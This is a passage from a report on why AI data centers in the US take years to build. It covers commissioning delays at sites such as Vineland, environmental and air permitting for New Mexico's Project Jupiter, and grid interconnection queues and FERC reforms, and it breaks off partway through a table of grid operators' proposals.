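Commissioning, the final testing of a facility, can add months even when all the equipment is in place. At Fairwater Atlanta, the fourth building's mechanical equipment appeared complete in February 2026, but Epoch AI dates the building's start of operation to June. For two later buildings at New Carlisle, Epoch AI added four months to its usual five to allow for commissioning and unfinished cooling.

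Rushing construction may just postpone problems until after a site opens. Cleanview, citing The Information, reports that the Abilene data center went offline for days at a time during its first winter because of faults in power and cooling equipment.

### Four months promised, ten or eleven taken

The Nebius data center in Vineland, New Jersey, shows how these delays combine. Nebius, a cloud computing company based in Amsterdam, rents the site from the developer DataOne, which had never built a data center in the United States. Intelligent Data Centres' *DataOne's new 300MW data centre with Nebius signals America's appetite for AI* reported that the first phase would take 20 weeks. In March 2025 DataOne aimed to reach 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. To save time, it planned to use precast concrete and as much factory-made equipment as possible.

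Knuhtsen and colleagues reconstructed what happened from company statements and satellite images:

| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | DataOne moves the first delivery from July to August |
| September 2025 | A DataOne executive announces that the 50 MW building is about to be delivered, but only enough chillers for 25 MW are going onto the roof |
| October 2025 | The first 25 MW is ready |
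| December 2025 | Crews are still installing the second set of chillers |
| January or February 2026 | The full 50 MW is ready |

Late deliveries from a few suppliers stretched four months to six, according to the executive. Installation and commissioning account for most of the other four or five months. Precast walls allowed the shell to go up very quickly, but this helped less than DataOne had hoped because the equipment inside took far longer to install.

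Knuhtsen and colleagues still consider 10 or 11 months very fast for the industry. The delay was large mainly because the promise was unrealistic.

Nebius disputes that it was late. It told the Financial Times that it had delivered all capacity due to its customer, Microsoft, on time, according to Cleanview's *Nebius Vineland*. Both accounts could be true, since the Microsoft contract may have had later dates than DataOne's public targets. However, thermal images published in March 2026 showed no heat coming from the building. Epoch AI still judges in *Microsoft-Nebius New Jersey* that 50 MW became operational around early 2026, based on DataOne's disclosures, SemiAnalysis's estimate and an April image showing enough chillers for that capacity. The chillers don't show whether the building actually runs at that power.

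Electricity may explain part of the confusion. The site gets only about 5 MW from the grid, and the state had not approved the gas engines that were supposed to supply the rest. Cleanview reports that in May 2026 Nebius announced it would use fuel cells instead. In September New Jersey fined DataOne $1.07 million over temporary gas engines on the site, according to Baxtel's *DataOne*. The 10 or 11 months cover only one sixth of the planned 300 MW campus, without its permanent power supply.

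### Has construction become less productive?

Data centers are going up faster, but productivity in American construction as a whole has fallen. In *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (2023), the economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found that value added per construction worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970, while productivity in the rest of the economy rose. They calculate that if construction productivity had instead grown by 1% a year, output per worker in the whole economy would have been about 10% higher by 2020.

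A developer can finish sooner by hiring three shifts instead of one, as at Abilene, even if each worker is no more productive. Low productivity matters for growth because it makes each new factory or power plant more expensive, which lowers b in the delay equation. Low productivity lengthens L only when there aren't enough workers.

One explanation for stagnant construction productivity is that regulation keeps building firms small. In *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* (2024), D'Amico, Glaeser, Gyourko and colleagues found that homes built per construction worker rose strongly from 1940 to 1970, then fell as land-use rules became stricter. They argue that these rules keep projects small, which keeps builders small and gives them less reason to invest in better methods. Construction firms are indeed smaller and less productive in places with stricter rules.

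D'Amico and colleagues estimate that homebuilders would be about 60% more productive if their firms were as large as those in manufacturing, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the estimate assumes that half of the observed link between size and productivity is causal. Goolsbee and Syverson also report that builders have become worse at turning materials into finished buildings, and that work has not shifted toward the states where construction is most productive. Firm size may only partly explain these two problems.

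Some of the decline may also be measurement error. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index. If a new house costs more because it has better insulation and wiring, but the index treats the whole increase as inflation, output looks lower than it was. Garcia and Molloy (2023), in *Can Measurement Error Explain Slow Productivity Growth in Construction?*, found that missed quality improvements bias the figures downward, but not by enough to turn weak growth into strong growth. Goolsbee and Syverson avoided price indexes by counting homes and square feet per worker, and these measures were also flat or falling. These counts also miss quality improvements, so they do not fully settle the question.

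The evidence is weakest for the kind of building that AI needs. Much of it concerns houses, which small firms build a few at a time under local rules. Economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics who used separate price indexes for individual types of building found rising productivity in several of them, including industrial buildings. Large data centers are more like industrial buildings than houses because a few big contractors build many nearly identical halls, often on a single campus. If small projects are what held homebuilding back, data centers should largely avoid this problem, though the power lines and substations they depend on may not.

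## What does environmental permitting require, and how long does it take?

Satellite images can show how long a data center took to build, but not how long it took to get the approvals needed beforehand. The best-known American approval process is review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970. The act requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects, but an agency that has done so properly may approve the project even if it expects serious damage.

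The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) covers only federal decisions, so a company that builds on private land with private money can often avoid it. According to the White House's *AI Assessment* (2025), the federal government does not expressly regulate AI data centers. The power lines and pipelines that serve a data center are more likely to need federal approval. A line across federal land needs permission from the agency that manages it, and an interstate gas pipeline needs approval from FERC. Filling in a federally protected wetland requires a Clean Water Act permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. The White House estimated that getting this permit takes about 1.5 to 2 years. Any of these decisions can trigger a NEPA review.

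### Three levels of federal review

| Level | What the agency does | Deadline since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | Confirms that the project belongs to a type that normally has no significant effect | None |
| Environmental assessment | Writes a short study to find out whether the effects could be significant | 1 year |
| Environmental impact statement | Studies the effects and the alternatives in full, publishes a draft, answers comments and issues a final version | 2 years |

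Most federal actions fall under an exclusion, which may require little more than a form. If an assessment finds no significant effect, the review ends. Otherwise, the agency prepares a full impact statement.

In January 2025 the White House put the average time for an impact statement at about four years, twice the deadline that Congress had set. A few very long reviews pull the average above the typical wait. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office responsible for NEPA, found that statements finished between 2010 and 2018 took an average of 4.5 years, with a median of 3.5. Those reviews predate the deadline, so newer ones may well be faster.

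Agencies can extend a deadline after consulting the applicant. Since July 2025, a developer can also pay 125% of the review's expected cost for a shorter deadline of one year for an impact statement or 180 days for an assessment. Paying helps only if the agency has enough staff to do the review.

### State reviews

Many states have laws like NEPA that cover their own decisions, according to Arnold & Porter's *Fast-Tracked but Not Frictionless* (2026). The stronger ones, such as California's, also cover the decisions of cities and counties. Nearly every large data center needs a local decision, such as one on zoning, so a project that isn't subject to NEPA can still face a full environmental review.

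Local governments often start with a short environmental study and then decide whether a project needs a full environmental impact statement. Skipping the full statement is risky because a court can reject that decision. In June 2026, the Minnesota Court of Appeals found that a city had not justified skipping it for a data center, and sent the matter back.

### Air permits for "major sources"

A data center that makes its own power usually needs an air permit as well. The Clean Air Act puts the heaviest requirements on new "major sources" of pollution. Where the air already meets federal standards, a major source is generally a plant that could emit at least 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant, or 100 tons for certain listed types of plant. Major sources must use the best available pollution controls and show that they won't make the local air significantly worse.

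States issue most of these permits. New Mexico has 90 days to decide on a permit for a smaller source and 180 days for a major one, counted from when officials rule that the application is complete.

A plant that could emit more than 250 tons can still qualify as a smaller source if it accepts a legally binding limit below that threshold. Regulators call such a plant a "synthetic minor" source. Developers therefore have a reason to ask for a limit just under 250 tons.

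The Supreme Court ruled in 2014, in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA*, that greenhouse gases alone cannot make a plant a major source. A very large gas-fired power plant can therefore be a "minor" source.

### Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter is a 1,400-acre data center campus that STACK Infrastructure and BorderPlex are developing for Oracle and OpenAI in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. County officials backed $165 billion in bonds for the project, according to *NM environment officials will hold public hearing on Project Jupiter air permits* (Prokop, 2026).

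The developers planned to power the campus with its own two gas plants, East and West. East could emit up to 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, but the developers requested a limit of 248.90 tons, according to the New Mexico Environment Department's *Incomplete Determination of Air Quality Permit Application No. 10732* (2025). The department's *Incomplete Determination of Air Quality Permit Application No. 10734* (2025) gives possible emissions of 388 tons for West and a requested limit of 249.97 tons, leaving a margin of 60 pounds a year below 250 tons.

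The department ruled both applications incomplete. It wrote that limits so close to the threshold were "not practically enforceable" and told the developers to lower them or apply for major-source permits. It also pointed out that each plant would add to the pollution from the other. Together, the developers were asking for about 499 tons, about twice the threshold.

The developers lowered East's limit by 3.9 tons, to 245.0 tons. The reduction was tiny for a plant whose nine turbines total about 2.4 GW, but it was enough for the New Mexico Environment Department to accept the application and announce that it intended to issue the permit by April 22, 2026, according to the department's *Air Quality Permit Application No. 10732* (2026).

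The state then received about 7,155 public comments, some supporting the plants and some opposing them. The state's environment secretary extended the deadline by 90 days, citing the need for hearings, the complexity of the case and the developers' plan to change the application (Kenney (2026), in *Air Quality Permit Application No. NSR 10732*). The new deadline was July 21. A major-source application accepted on the same day as East's would have had the same deadline, so staying under the threshold saved the developers no time.

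By then they were about to give up on turbines. In April they applied instead for fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction without burning it. The target for nitrogen oxides fell to about 37 tons a year, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues.

The new application went through a separate review. By early July the state had received about 22,500 comments, along with reports that some carried the names of people who had not agreed to submit them. The New Mexico Environment Department's draft analysis, *Statement of Basis* (2026), found that the plant would not break air quality standards. The state had until November 23 to decide, according to News From The States. In the meantime, the state's supreme court paused the case, then let it resume in September, according to *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit* (Salas, 2026).

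Fuel cells still need gas, which was supposed to come through a new 17-mile pipeline. The pipeline company applied to FERC for a "blanket certificate", which gives small projects quick approval unless someone sustains an objection. The New Mexico State Land Office refused to let the pipeline cross state land. FERC's staff objected because the state's historic preservation office had not signed off. The company did not resolve this within 30 days, so FERC opened a full review and demanded a study of routes that avoid state land.

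| Date | Power plant | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | State receives the two gas-plant applications (17th) | |
| December 2025 | State rules both incomplete (17th) | |
| January 2026 | State accepts East's application (22nd) | Company applies to FERC (29th) |
| March 2026 | State extends its deadline to July 21 (23rd) | State Land Office refuses a right-of-way (20th) |
| April 2026 | Developers switch to fuel cells (27th) | FERC staff object (13th) |
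| May 2026 | | FERC opens a full review (15th) |
| July 2026 | State drafts its analysis of the fuel cells (29th) | Trade press reports another refusal by the State Land Office (20th) |
| September 2026 | State supreme court lifts its pause (17th) | |
| November 2026 | Local press reports that the state and the developers want a later hearing (5th) | |

The state's letters confirm the dates that Knuhtsen and colleagues give for the gas plants. Knuhtsen and colleagues date the switch to April 27, and the state's file gives the same date for the fuel cells' air modeling. The pipeline dates up to May come only from their account.

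Knuhtsen and colleagues concluded that the campus would not have power until 2029. Oracle had told investors in June that it would deliver capacity to its customer in the first half of 2027, and it still described the project as on schedule after the State Land Office's refusal, according to Oladimeji (2026). ConstructConnect reports that the federal Bureau of Land Management has authorized the pipeline.

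Later events fit the pessimistic estimate better. In October, crews had not started on the power plant (Gentin, 2026, *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*). In November, the developers asked for a delay for the first time, while finished buildings had no power (Gentin, 2026, *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*).

### What has changed since 2025

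In May 2025, the Supreme Court made NEPA reviews easier to defend. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. A lower court had overturned the railway's approval because the agency had not looked closely enough at the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that decision, holding that judges should defer substantially to an agency's choices about what to study, and that the agency did not have to study the effects of separate projects.

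The ruling should allow shorter reviews, because agencies have less reason to cover every conceivable effect in case someone sues. An agency reviewing a pipeline to a data center also has a better argument for leaving the data center's effects out of its review. That argument is weaker if the pipeline serves only that data center, because the two are then hardly separate projects.

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14318, which directed agencies to create new categorical exclusions for data centers and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to streamline its permits. An exclusion could replace a years-long review with a brief check, but only for projects subject to NEPA.

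The Army Corps has added data centers by name to its nationwide permits, according to Arnold & Porter. These are general permits that the Corps issues in advance for small, similar projects, so developers don't have to wait for individual permits. The nationwide permit for commercial buildings covers projects that destroy at most half an acre of wetland or stream, so a campus of several hundred acres may not qualify unless its designers can build around the water.

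EPA's changes affect air permits, where data centers with their own power plants have more to gain. Arnold & Porter describes several:

- EPA has moved to let developers start building the parts of a major source that emit nothing before they have the air permit.
- It has proposed dropping the federal requirement for public notice of permits for smaller sources.
- A rule from January 2026 sets looser standards for smaller "temporary" gas turbines and exempts some turbines from the rules for stationary sources if they count as mobile. Courts are still considering how far that idea stretches.

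Project Jupiter suggests that the benefits of these changes would be limited. The developers could already build the data halls without an air permit, because the halls emit nothing and belong to a different company from the power plant. Building early let them finish the halls sooner, but the halls still have no electricity. The first applications were for smaller-source permits, so without a notice requirement they might have drawn far fewer than 7,155 comments. But New Mexico's own rules require public notice and forbid building a plant before it has a permit, and a looser federal rule does not override them.

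The SPEED Act, which the House of Representatives passed in December 2025 and sent to the Senate, would go further. It would narrow the range of effects that a NEPA review has to cover and cut the time for challenging a federal approval in court from six years to 150 days. It would not affect state air permits or a state's refusal to let a pipeline cross its land.

### Is review itself the cause of the delay?

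Abolishing impact statements would not necessarily save the four years they take on average. Agencies write full statements for the largest and most controversial projects, which would tend to be slow anyway. The average also includes time when a developer is changing the design or looking for money. And the White House notes that companies can generally apply for several approvals at the same time, so a long review may not delay the project at all.

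The air permit probably wasn't the binding constraint at Project Jupiter, though for months it seemed to be. If the state had approved the gas plants on April 22, 2026, as it first intended, the developers would still have had to secure some of the turbines. The application for West listed 34 units of two makes "depending on availability for purchase", at a time when turbines had lead times of several years. And neither turbines nor fuel cells could have run without the pipeline.

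The state's timing also depended on what the developers submitted. The state took 66 days to accept East's application, partly because information was missing, and the switch to fuel cells then restarted the process. The November 2026 deadline is just over a year after the first application, compared with about five months under the original schedule.

The pipeline is much better evidence that approvals cause delay. It would cost about $60 million, according to Prokop. The contract called for gas by August 15, 2026, less than seven months after the application to FERC. If Knuhtsen and colleagues are right about 2029, most of the delay comes from approvals, because laying 17 miles of pipe does not take years.

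Even here, "environmental review" only loosely describes what went wrong. The first refusal came from the State Land Office, which acts as a landlord and can turn down a tenant. According to Oladimeji, it objected to the project's water use and carbon emissions, and also to how little money the state would earn. The missing signature at FERC concerned historic preservation, which has its own law. A faster NEPA process would not have produced either approval.

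The developers also chose a plan that relied on a single pipeline, an expedited certificate and a route across state land that the state had not agreed to, so a problem with any one of them could delay the project. A developer with two possible fuel supplies, or a site beside an existing pipeline, could have gone through the same reviews and lost much less time.

Supplying the fuel cells may add to the legal delay. Opponents argue in the New Mexico Environmental Law Center's *Emergency Motion for Hearing Consistent with Due Process Guarantees* (2026) that Bloom Energy, the fuel cell maker, has never supplied a plant of this size and may not be able to get the minerals it needs. They have an interest in making the project look impractical, but 2.5 GW would take about 7,700 units at 325 kilowatts each.

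The developers' lawyer told a scheduling meeting that delay would cost them $325 million a month from November 2026, according to KANW (2026). At that rate, waiting until January 2029 would cost about $8.5 billion, roughly 140 times the price of the pipeline. The lawyer was arguing for an early hearing and had a strong incentive to give a high figure, but even a tenth of that total would be about 14 times the pipeline's price.

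### What review protects

In its first review of Jupiter's gas plants, the state found problems with the developers' emission estimates. The developers had lowered them by 10% because they assumed the turbines would not always run at full output, and the state told them to recalculate without that reduction. It also asked them to justify their formaldehyde figures and document how much sulfur the gas contained. Without these checks, neighbors would have had to rely on the developers' own estimates.

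Permitting pressure probably also led to a cleaner plant. The fuel cells would emit about 93% less nitrogen oxide than the amount requested in the permit applications for the two gas plants. Oracle (2026) presents the switch as a way to cut emissions and water use, while Knuhtsen and colleagues attribute it to the turbines not getting through permitting in time. Both explanations can be true, but Oracle switched only after the permits ran into trouble.

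The state has reason to be careful because the site borders an area that already fails the federal ozone standard. The New Mexico Environment Department calculated that the fuel cells would add 0.18 micrograms of ozone per cubic meter of air, well below the 1.96 that regulators treat as significant. But Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026) reported that in October the department's staff noticed some estimated pollutant concentrations had doubled in newer modeling. A permit issued in July would have relied on the older estimates.

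Permitting mistakes are hard to correct once a plant is built. The hearing officer in the case warned that if the plant went ahead without a thorough investigation, "you'll never get rid of it", because the owners would have invested too much. Two days later the officer moved the hearing up by five weeks, according to the New Mexico Environmental Law Center. Under the new schedule, opponents had to submit their technical evidence on the day the department planned to release thousands of pages of records. This is the opponents' account, but if accurate, it shows how a faster hearing can leave outsiders without time to check the records.

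Review also misses effects that people may care about more. The power plant could emit 10.1 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, about twice the emissions of Albuquerque, according to *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park* (D'Ammassa, 2026). The state still classifies the plant as a minor source for the main construction permit in its draft analysis, because none of its other pollutants reaches 250 tons.

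## Why does connecting to the electricity grid take years?

A project can have all its permits and still wait years for a grid connection. Most regions have two interconnection queues, one for power plants and one for large electricity users such as data centers. The queues affect each other, since a new data center in a region short of power depends on new plants getting through the other queue.

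### How a power plant gets connected

A developer first files an interconnection request, which gives the plant's location, size and planned opening date. Engineers at the grid operator, or at the local utility where there is no grid operator, then do an impact study. Electricity spreads over every available path between a plant and its customers, so a new plant can overload a line two counties away. The engineers look for overloads like this and list the upgrades that would prevent them, such as a larger transformer or a rebuilt line.

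A more detailed study then works out the design and cost of those upgrades. If the developer accepts the cost, the two sides sign an interconnection agreement, which sets the terms and who pays for what. Then the utility builds its upgrades while the developer builds the plant.

*Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink et al., 2025), the annual survey by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, found that plants smaller than 5 MW took a median of 12 months from connection request to agreement. Plants of 20 MW or more took about 30 months, with little difference by size.

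### How one withdrawal delays other projects

Each study assumes that the plants ahead in the queue will be built, so the results change when one of them drops out. Suppose part of the grid has room for 300 MW of new generation, and a $60 million upgrade would make room for another 400 MW. Plants A, B and C apply in that order. Under the simplest first-come, first-served rule, the first plant that doesn't fit pays for the whole upgrade.

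| | A (300 MW) pays | B (200 MW) pays | C (200 MW) pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three stay | $0 | $60 million | $0 |
| B withdraws | $0 | – | $60 million |
| A withdraws | – | $0 | $60 million |

If B withdraws after seeing its bill, engineers have to study C again, and C's bill rises from nothing to $60 million. C may then withdraw too, which changes the study results for every project behind it.

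A plant that withdraws late does the most damage because more studies of other plants already depend on it. Among the 2024 withdrawals whose timing Rand and colleagues could determine, more than a third came during or after the detailed study.

### How long power plants wait

The first three figures in this table come from Rand and colleagues. The later ones come from the *Generator Interconnection Progress Report* (2026) by Advanced Energy United, an industry advocacy group, and *Queues Are Healing* (2026) by Interconnection.fyi, the company that supplies Berkeley Lab's data.

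| Plants that opened in | Median wait from request to operation |
|---|---|
| 2008 | 22 months |
| 2015 | 36 months |
| 2024 | 55 months |
| 2025 | 60 to 66 months |
| First half of 2026 | 58 months |

The 2024 figure probably understates the wait in most of the country, because 55% of the plants in that year's sample were in Texas, where connections tend to be faster.

The waits in the table are also measured only from the date a developer files a request. PJM stopped reviewing new requests in 2022 and did not start again until 2026. Someone who wanted to build a gas plant in Pennsylvania in 2023 could wait three years just to enter the queue, and the table would not include that time.

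Much of the delay comes after the studies. Among plants that opened in 2024, the median time from signing a connection agreement to operation was 35 months, up from 11 months in 2007, according to Rand and colleagues. The data cover only 1,161 plants, but they suggest that the studies may account for less than half of the total wait. The typical solar project built in California since 2018 took more than four years to start operating after signing its agreement, largely because developers had trouble finding a buyer for the power and getting permits, and had to wait for transmission lines.

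Faster grid-connection studies help less when developers are also waiting for equipment. Many grid operators are adopting automation and AI software for their studies, according to the American Public Power Association. But even if software cut a three-year study to one year, a project that also had to wait four years for a gas turbine might not open any sooner.

### Why queue size is a poor guide to what will be built

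At the end of 2025, power plants and batteries with a combined capacity of 2,061 GW were waiting to connect to the US grid, according to Berkeley Lab's 2026 figures, which the American Public Power Association summarizes. That exceeds the capacity of all the power plants already operating in the country, about 1,320 GW, but it does not mean that US generation is about to more than double.

Only 13% of the capacity that entered the queues between 2000 and 2020 was operating by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75%. More than 40% withdraw even after signing an agreement. In 2025, developers withdrew over 750 GW, while about 50 GW of queued projects began operating, according to Interconnection.fyi. At that rate, building everything in the queue would take about 40 years.

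The mix of projects in a queue also affects how much gets built, so a queue can shrink while the amount eventually built goes up. For requests filed from 2000 to 2019, 17% of gas capacity had opened by the end of 2024, compared with 9% of solar and 5% of batteries. If those rates still held, the 253 GW of gas in the queue at the end of 2025 would produce about 43 GW of working plants, and the 749 GW of storage only about 37 GW. The battery rate will probably be higher, since the industry was tiny for most of that period.

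Withdrawals from the queue are not always cancellations. In May 2026, PJM removed 353 projects totaling 43 GW from its old queue because they had not reapplied under its new rules, Interconnection.fyi reports. Some of the developers may have abandoned their projects years earlier.

Estimates of the queue's size differ. S&P Global's *US Interconnection Queues See Natural Gas Surge as Renewables' Share Declines* (2026) puts it at 1,740 GW in June 2026, while Interconnection.fyi counted 1,919 GW at the end of that month. Neither source explains the difference, but most of it probably comes from which utilities each includes. S&P Global covers the seven grid operators and the major utilities elsewhere. The Berkeley Lab dataset that Interconnection.fyi supplies covers 50 areas outside the grid operators.

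The regional figures support this explanation. S&P Global's numbers for the seven grid operators in Wilson (2026), *US interconnection queue reforms make impact as withdrawn capacity tops 1.8 TW*, add up to about 1,120 GW, which leaves about 620 GW for everywhere else. Berkeley Lab's latest figures for the West and Southeast outside the grid operators total roughly 730 GW. That difference would explain about 110 GW of the 179 GW gap, though the dates don't match exactly.

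Both counts also seem to miss most of the new requests in PJM. Wilson counts only 31 GW there but notes that more than 200 GW of new projects had qualified for PJM's first round of studies under its new rules. Interconnection.fyi recorded 224 GW of new requests nationwide in the first half of 2026, with the most in Texas and the West, so it can't have included most of PJM's. Adding all the missing requests would raise either total by more than 10%.

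### Phantom data centers

The queue for large loads is even harder to interpret. In Texas, requests to connect to ERCOT's grid passed 410 GW by April 2026, most of them for data centers. ERCOT's record demand is about 86 GW. The requests are also about 20 times the combined power, including cooling, of the 96 AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks.

Developers request far more power than they expect to use because a request costs little compared with the value of an early connection. Suppose a cloud company wants one 500 MW data center. Three developers compete to build it, and each applies at four sites to see which utility can connect it soonest. The utilities then receive requests for 6,000 MW to serve a customer that needs at most 500 MW. Some people who own land near a power line also apply, hoping to sell the land for more once it has a place in the queue. Even a serious developer may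 request enough power for a full campus that will take a decade to fill, if it ever fills.

Utilities have to plan for this demand without knowing how much of it is real. According to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), ComEd, the utility for Chicago and northern Illinois, told PJM to expect 11 GW of additional demand by 2040, 6 GW more than it had forecast a year earlier. If a utility builds for customers who never arrive, its other customers may have to pay for the unused equipment, but if it assumes most requests are fake, the real data centers wait longer.

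Texas tried to deal with this through Senate Bill 6, which the governor signed in June 2025. It applies to new customers of 75 MW or more and requires them to:

- pay at least $100,000 for the first study
- show that they own, lease or otherwise control the site
- provide financial security
- disclose any similar request that would lead them to change, delay or drop this one if it succeeded

The law also requires large customers that connect after 2025 to have equipment for cutting their demand when ERCOT orders blackouts. In an emergency, ERCOT can tell some of them to switch to their backup generators.

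The 410 GW figure came ten months after the governor signed the law, so the law had not stopped the flood of requests by then. This isn't quite a fair test, because the law left many of the details to the state's utility commission, which needed time to write the rules. But the study fee alone was unlikely to deter many applicants, because $100,000 is less than a thousandth of 1% of the total cost of a gigawatt AI data center. Requiring site control and financial security should deter more speculators, because tying up land and money at four sites costs much more than filing four applications. The governor's pause on new connections in August 2026 makes the law's effect harder to measure.

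### Who pays for the upgrades

Outside Texas, power plant developers usually pay for the grid upgrades their plants require. This encourages them to build where the grid has spare capacity, but an unexpectedly large bill can force a developer to cancel a project.

Utilities have traditionally charged large electricity users for their own connections and spread the cost of upgrading the wider network over everyone who uses it. That worked reasonably well when a new factory needed 20 MW and the extra lines also helped its neighbors, but it works much less well when a single customer needs 1,000 MW. If a utility with a million other customers spends $200 million on lines for a data center that never opens, each of those customers ends up paying $200 plus interest.

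Making the data center pay for its grid connection protects the utility's other customers and discourages speculation. Even a $200 million payment would be about half a percent of the cost of a gigawatt AI data center. But paying doesn't shorten the work, because the utility still has to order the transformers and build the line.

Regulators also disagree over who has authority. FERC controls the rates and terms for using the interstate transmission network. States control what retail customers pay, where companies can build and who may sell them electricity, as the Troutman Energy Report explains. A federal rule can show how much a data center adds to the cost of the network, but a state may still have to decide how much of that cost to charge the data center.

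### Studying projects in groups

In 2023, FERC issued its main reform for connecting power plants, Order 2023, which requires grid operators and utilities to study projects in clusters instead of one at a time. Developers must put down larger deposits and control 90% of their site when they apply, and they can face penalties if they withdraw late. Grid operators can also face penalties if they finish their studies late.

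In the example above, all three plants would share the cost of the $60 million upgrade under a cluster study. If they split it by size, A would pay about $26 million and B and C about $17 million each. If B withdrew, A's bill would rise to $36 million and C's to $24 million. No plant's bill would jump from zero to $60 million, though engineers would still have to redo the calculations.

The connection process shows signs of improving. Projects that withdrew in the first half of 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, down from 35 months in 2025 and 40 months in 2024, according to Interconnection.fyi, which attributes the drop to Order 2023. Capacity with a draft or signed interconnection agreement rose from 408 GW at the end of 2024 to 536 GW a year later.

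It is less clear how much of this comes from the order. Texas, where the order doesn't apply, also signed a record amount of new agreements in 2025. In July 2025, Congress decided to phase out tax credits for wind and solar sooner, which gave many developers another reason to withdraw. Once the oldest projects have left the queue, the next ones to withdraw will tend to be newer, whatever the rules are.

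The shorter wait for plants that opened in early 2026 is even weaker evidence. The median wait was 4.8 years, so a typical plant in that group applied in 2021, two years before FERC issued the order. Most plants that go through the entire new process will open later.

Clusters can also fall behind. In November 2026, FERC approved changes to speed up the Midwestern grid operator MISO's older clusters, which contain about 125 GW. MISO had warned that these clusters would otherwise be delayed (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process*).

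### Connecting first and managing congestion later

Texas uses a different approach, called "connect and manage". ERCOT lets a power plant connect without waiting for upgrades to the wider network. When the lines are full, ERCOT tells some plants to produce less. Developers get connected sooner but risk not being able to sell all their power.

Since 2010, grid connection requests in Texas have taken an average of about 23 months to reach an agreement, compared with about 35 months for similar connections elsewhere, according to Rand and colleagues. Texas also has the highest completion rate of any region, although only 22% of the capacity requested there between 2000 and 2019 had opened by the end of 2024.

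In other regions, plants that agreed to use the network only when it had room took 35 months to get through the process, almost as long as the roughly 36 months for plants that wanted guaranteed access. The connection terms therefore don't explain why Texas is a year faster. The most likely explanation is that ERCOT doesn't make a plant wait for the grid operator to identify network upgrades and divide up the cost.

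The approach doesn't remove the need for new lines. If too many plants connect behind the same bottleneck, much of their electricity never reaches customers, and the state eventually has to build more transmission. Until then, the plants can still sell some power.

### Fast tracks

Several grid operators have set up faster routes for selected power plants. FERC approved PJM's newest one in June 2026, and it will take up to ten requests a year for two years (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for 'shovel-ready' power projects*). Each plant must have a capacity of at least 250 MW and be able to open within three years. Twenty plants of the minimum size would provide 5 GW. PJM has forecast that peak demand will grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, so the plants would have to be much larger than the minimum to meet most of that growth.

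A fast track helps the plants that get in, but it can slow the others if the same engineers have to study both. Someone also has to decide which projects deserve to go first. MISO proposed a 120-day study for data centers above 200 MW that come with new power plants in the same area (Howland, 2026, *MISO proposes fast-track large load, generation study process*). Critics told FERC that the plan would favor utilities that own power plants over independent power companies, and that it did too little to protect other customers from the cost (Howland, 2026, *Clean energy groups, states oppose MISO's large load-generation study plan*).

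Other fast tracks avoid this conflict by reusing existing connections. PJM (2026) lists one that lets a new plant take over the connection rights of a plant that is closing, and another that lets owners add capacity behind an existing connection. For example, a battery next to a solar farm can use the farm's line in the evening. These routes need fewer upgrades, but they only work where a suitable connection exists.

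Some people have proposed auctions instead. A grid operator with room for 500 MW would sell it to the highest bidders, and the money could pay for upgrades or lower other customers' bills. This would discourage speculation, since a developer with no real plans would have to outbid developers who intend to build. Data center companies could probably outbid almost any other business, though, so a region that wanted new housing or factories might have to set some capacity aside for them.

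### Flexible connections for data centers

Utilities build the grid for the few hours a year when demand is highest. Suppose a region's lines can carry 10 GW, and its customers use more than 9 GW for only 40 hours a year. A 1 GW data center that needs power all the time has to wait for a new line, but one that can shut down during those 40 hours, less than half a percent of the year, could connect now.

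On the same assumptions as before, idle chips in a gigawatt data center waste about $1 million an hour. Shutting down for 1% of the year would therefore waste about $90 million, while opening a year sooner would be worth up to $8.5 billion. Even a data center that had to shut down for a quarter of the year, at a cost of about $2.2 billion annually, could benefit overall if accepting this restriction got it connected a year earlier and the restriction ended within three or four years.

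These figures overstate the gain for a company that can put its chips in another building while it waits. They also leave out the effect of interruptions on customers who expect an answer in seconds. But they suggest that many AI companies should be willing to accept quite frequent interruptions, especially if on-site batteries or generators can cover some of them.

Whether the customer has a choice matters. PJM asked for the power to cut off new large loads during a shortage if they had not brought matching new power plants. The plan covered customers of at least 50 MW that started service after June 1, 2027, according to Power Magazine. In October 2026 FERC rejected most of the plan, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

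### FERC's six orders

On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered all six grid operators it regulates, which do not include ERCOT, to defend their rules for large loads or explain how they would fix them. It found that the rules appeared to be unjust and unreasonable. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would impose its own solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

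The order to PJM calls for a clear process for applications and studies, more openness about upgrade costs, contracts that keep those costs from shifting to other customers, and new services for flexible customers. It also calls for rules on power plants built close to large loads. It suggests defining a large load as a new customer of at least 50 MW, compared with 20 MW in the Department of Energy's October 2025 proposal.

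The grid operators had 60 days to answer, but FERC extended the deadline to mid-November. All six proposed new rules between November 13 and 19, according to the investment newsletter *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (Gayed, 2026). Four of the operators would reduce the power supplied to "non-firm" customers, who don't have guaranteed service, when the wholesale price of electricity rises above a set level.

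| Grid operator | Price that triggers cuts, per MWh | Other proposed terms |
|---|---|---|
| SPP (central states) | $25 | Region pays at most $500,000 per MW or $25 million toward upgrades, whichever is less |
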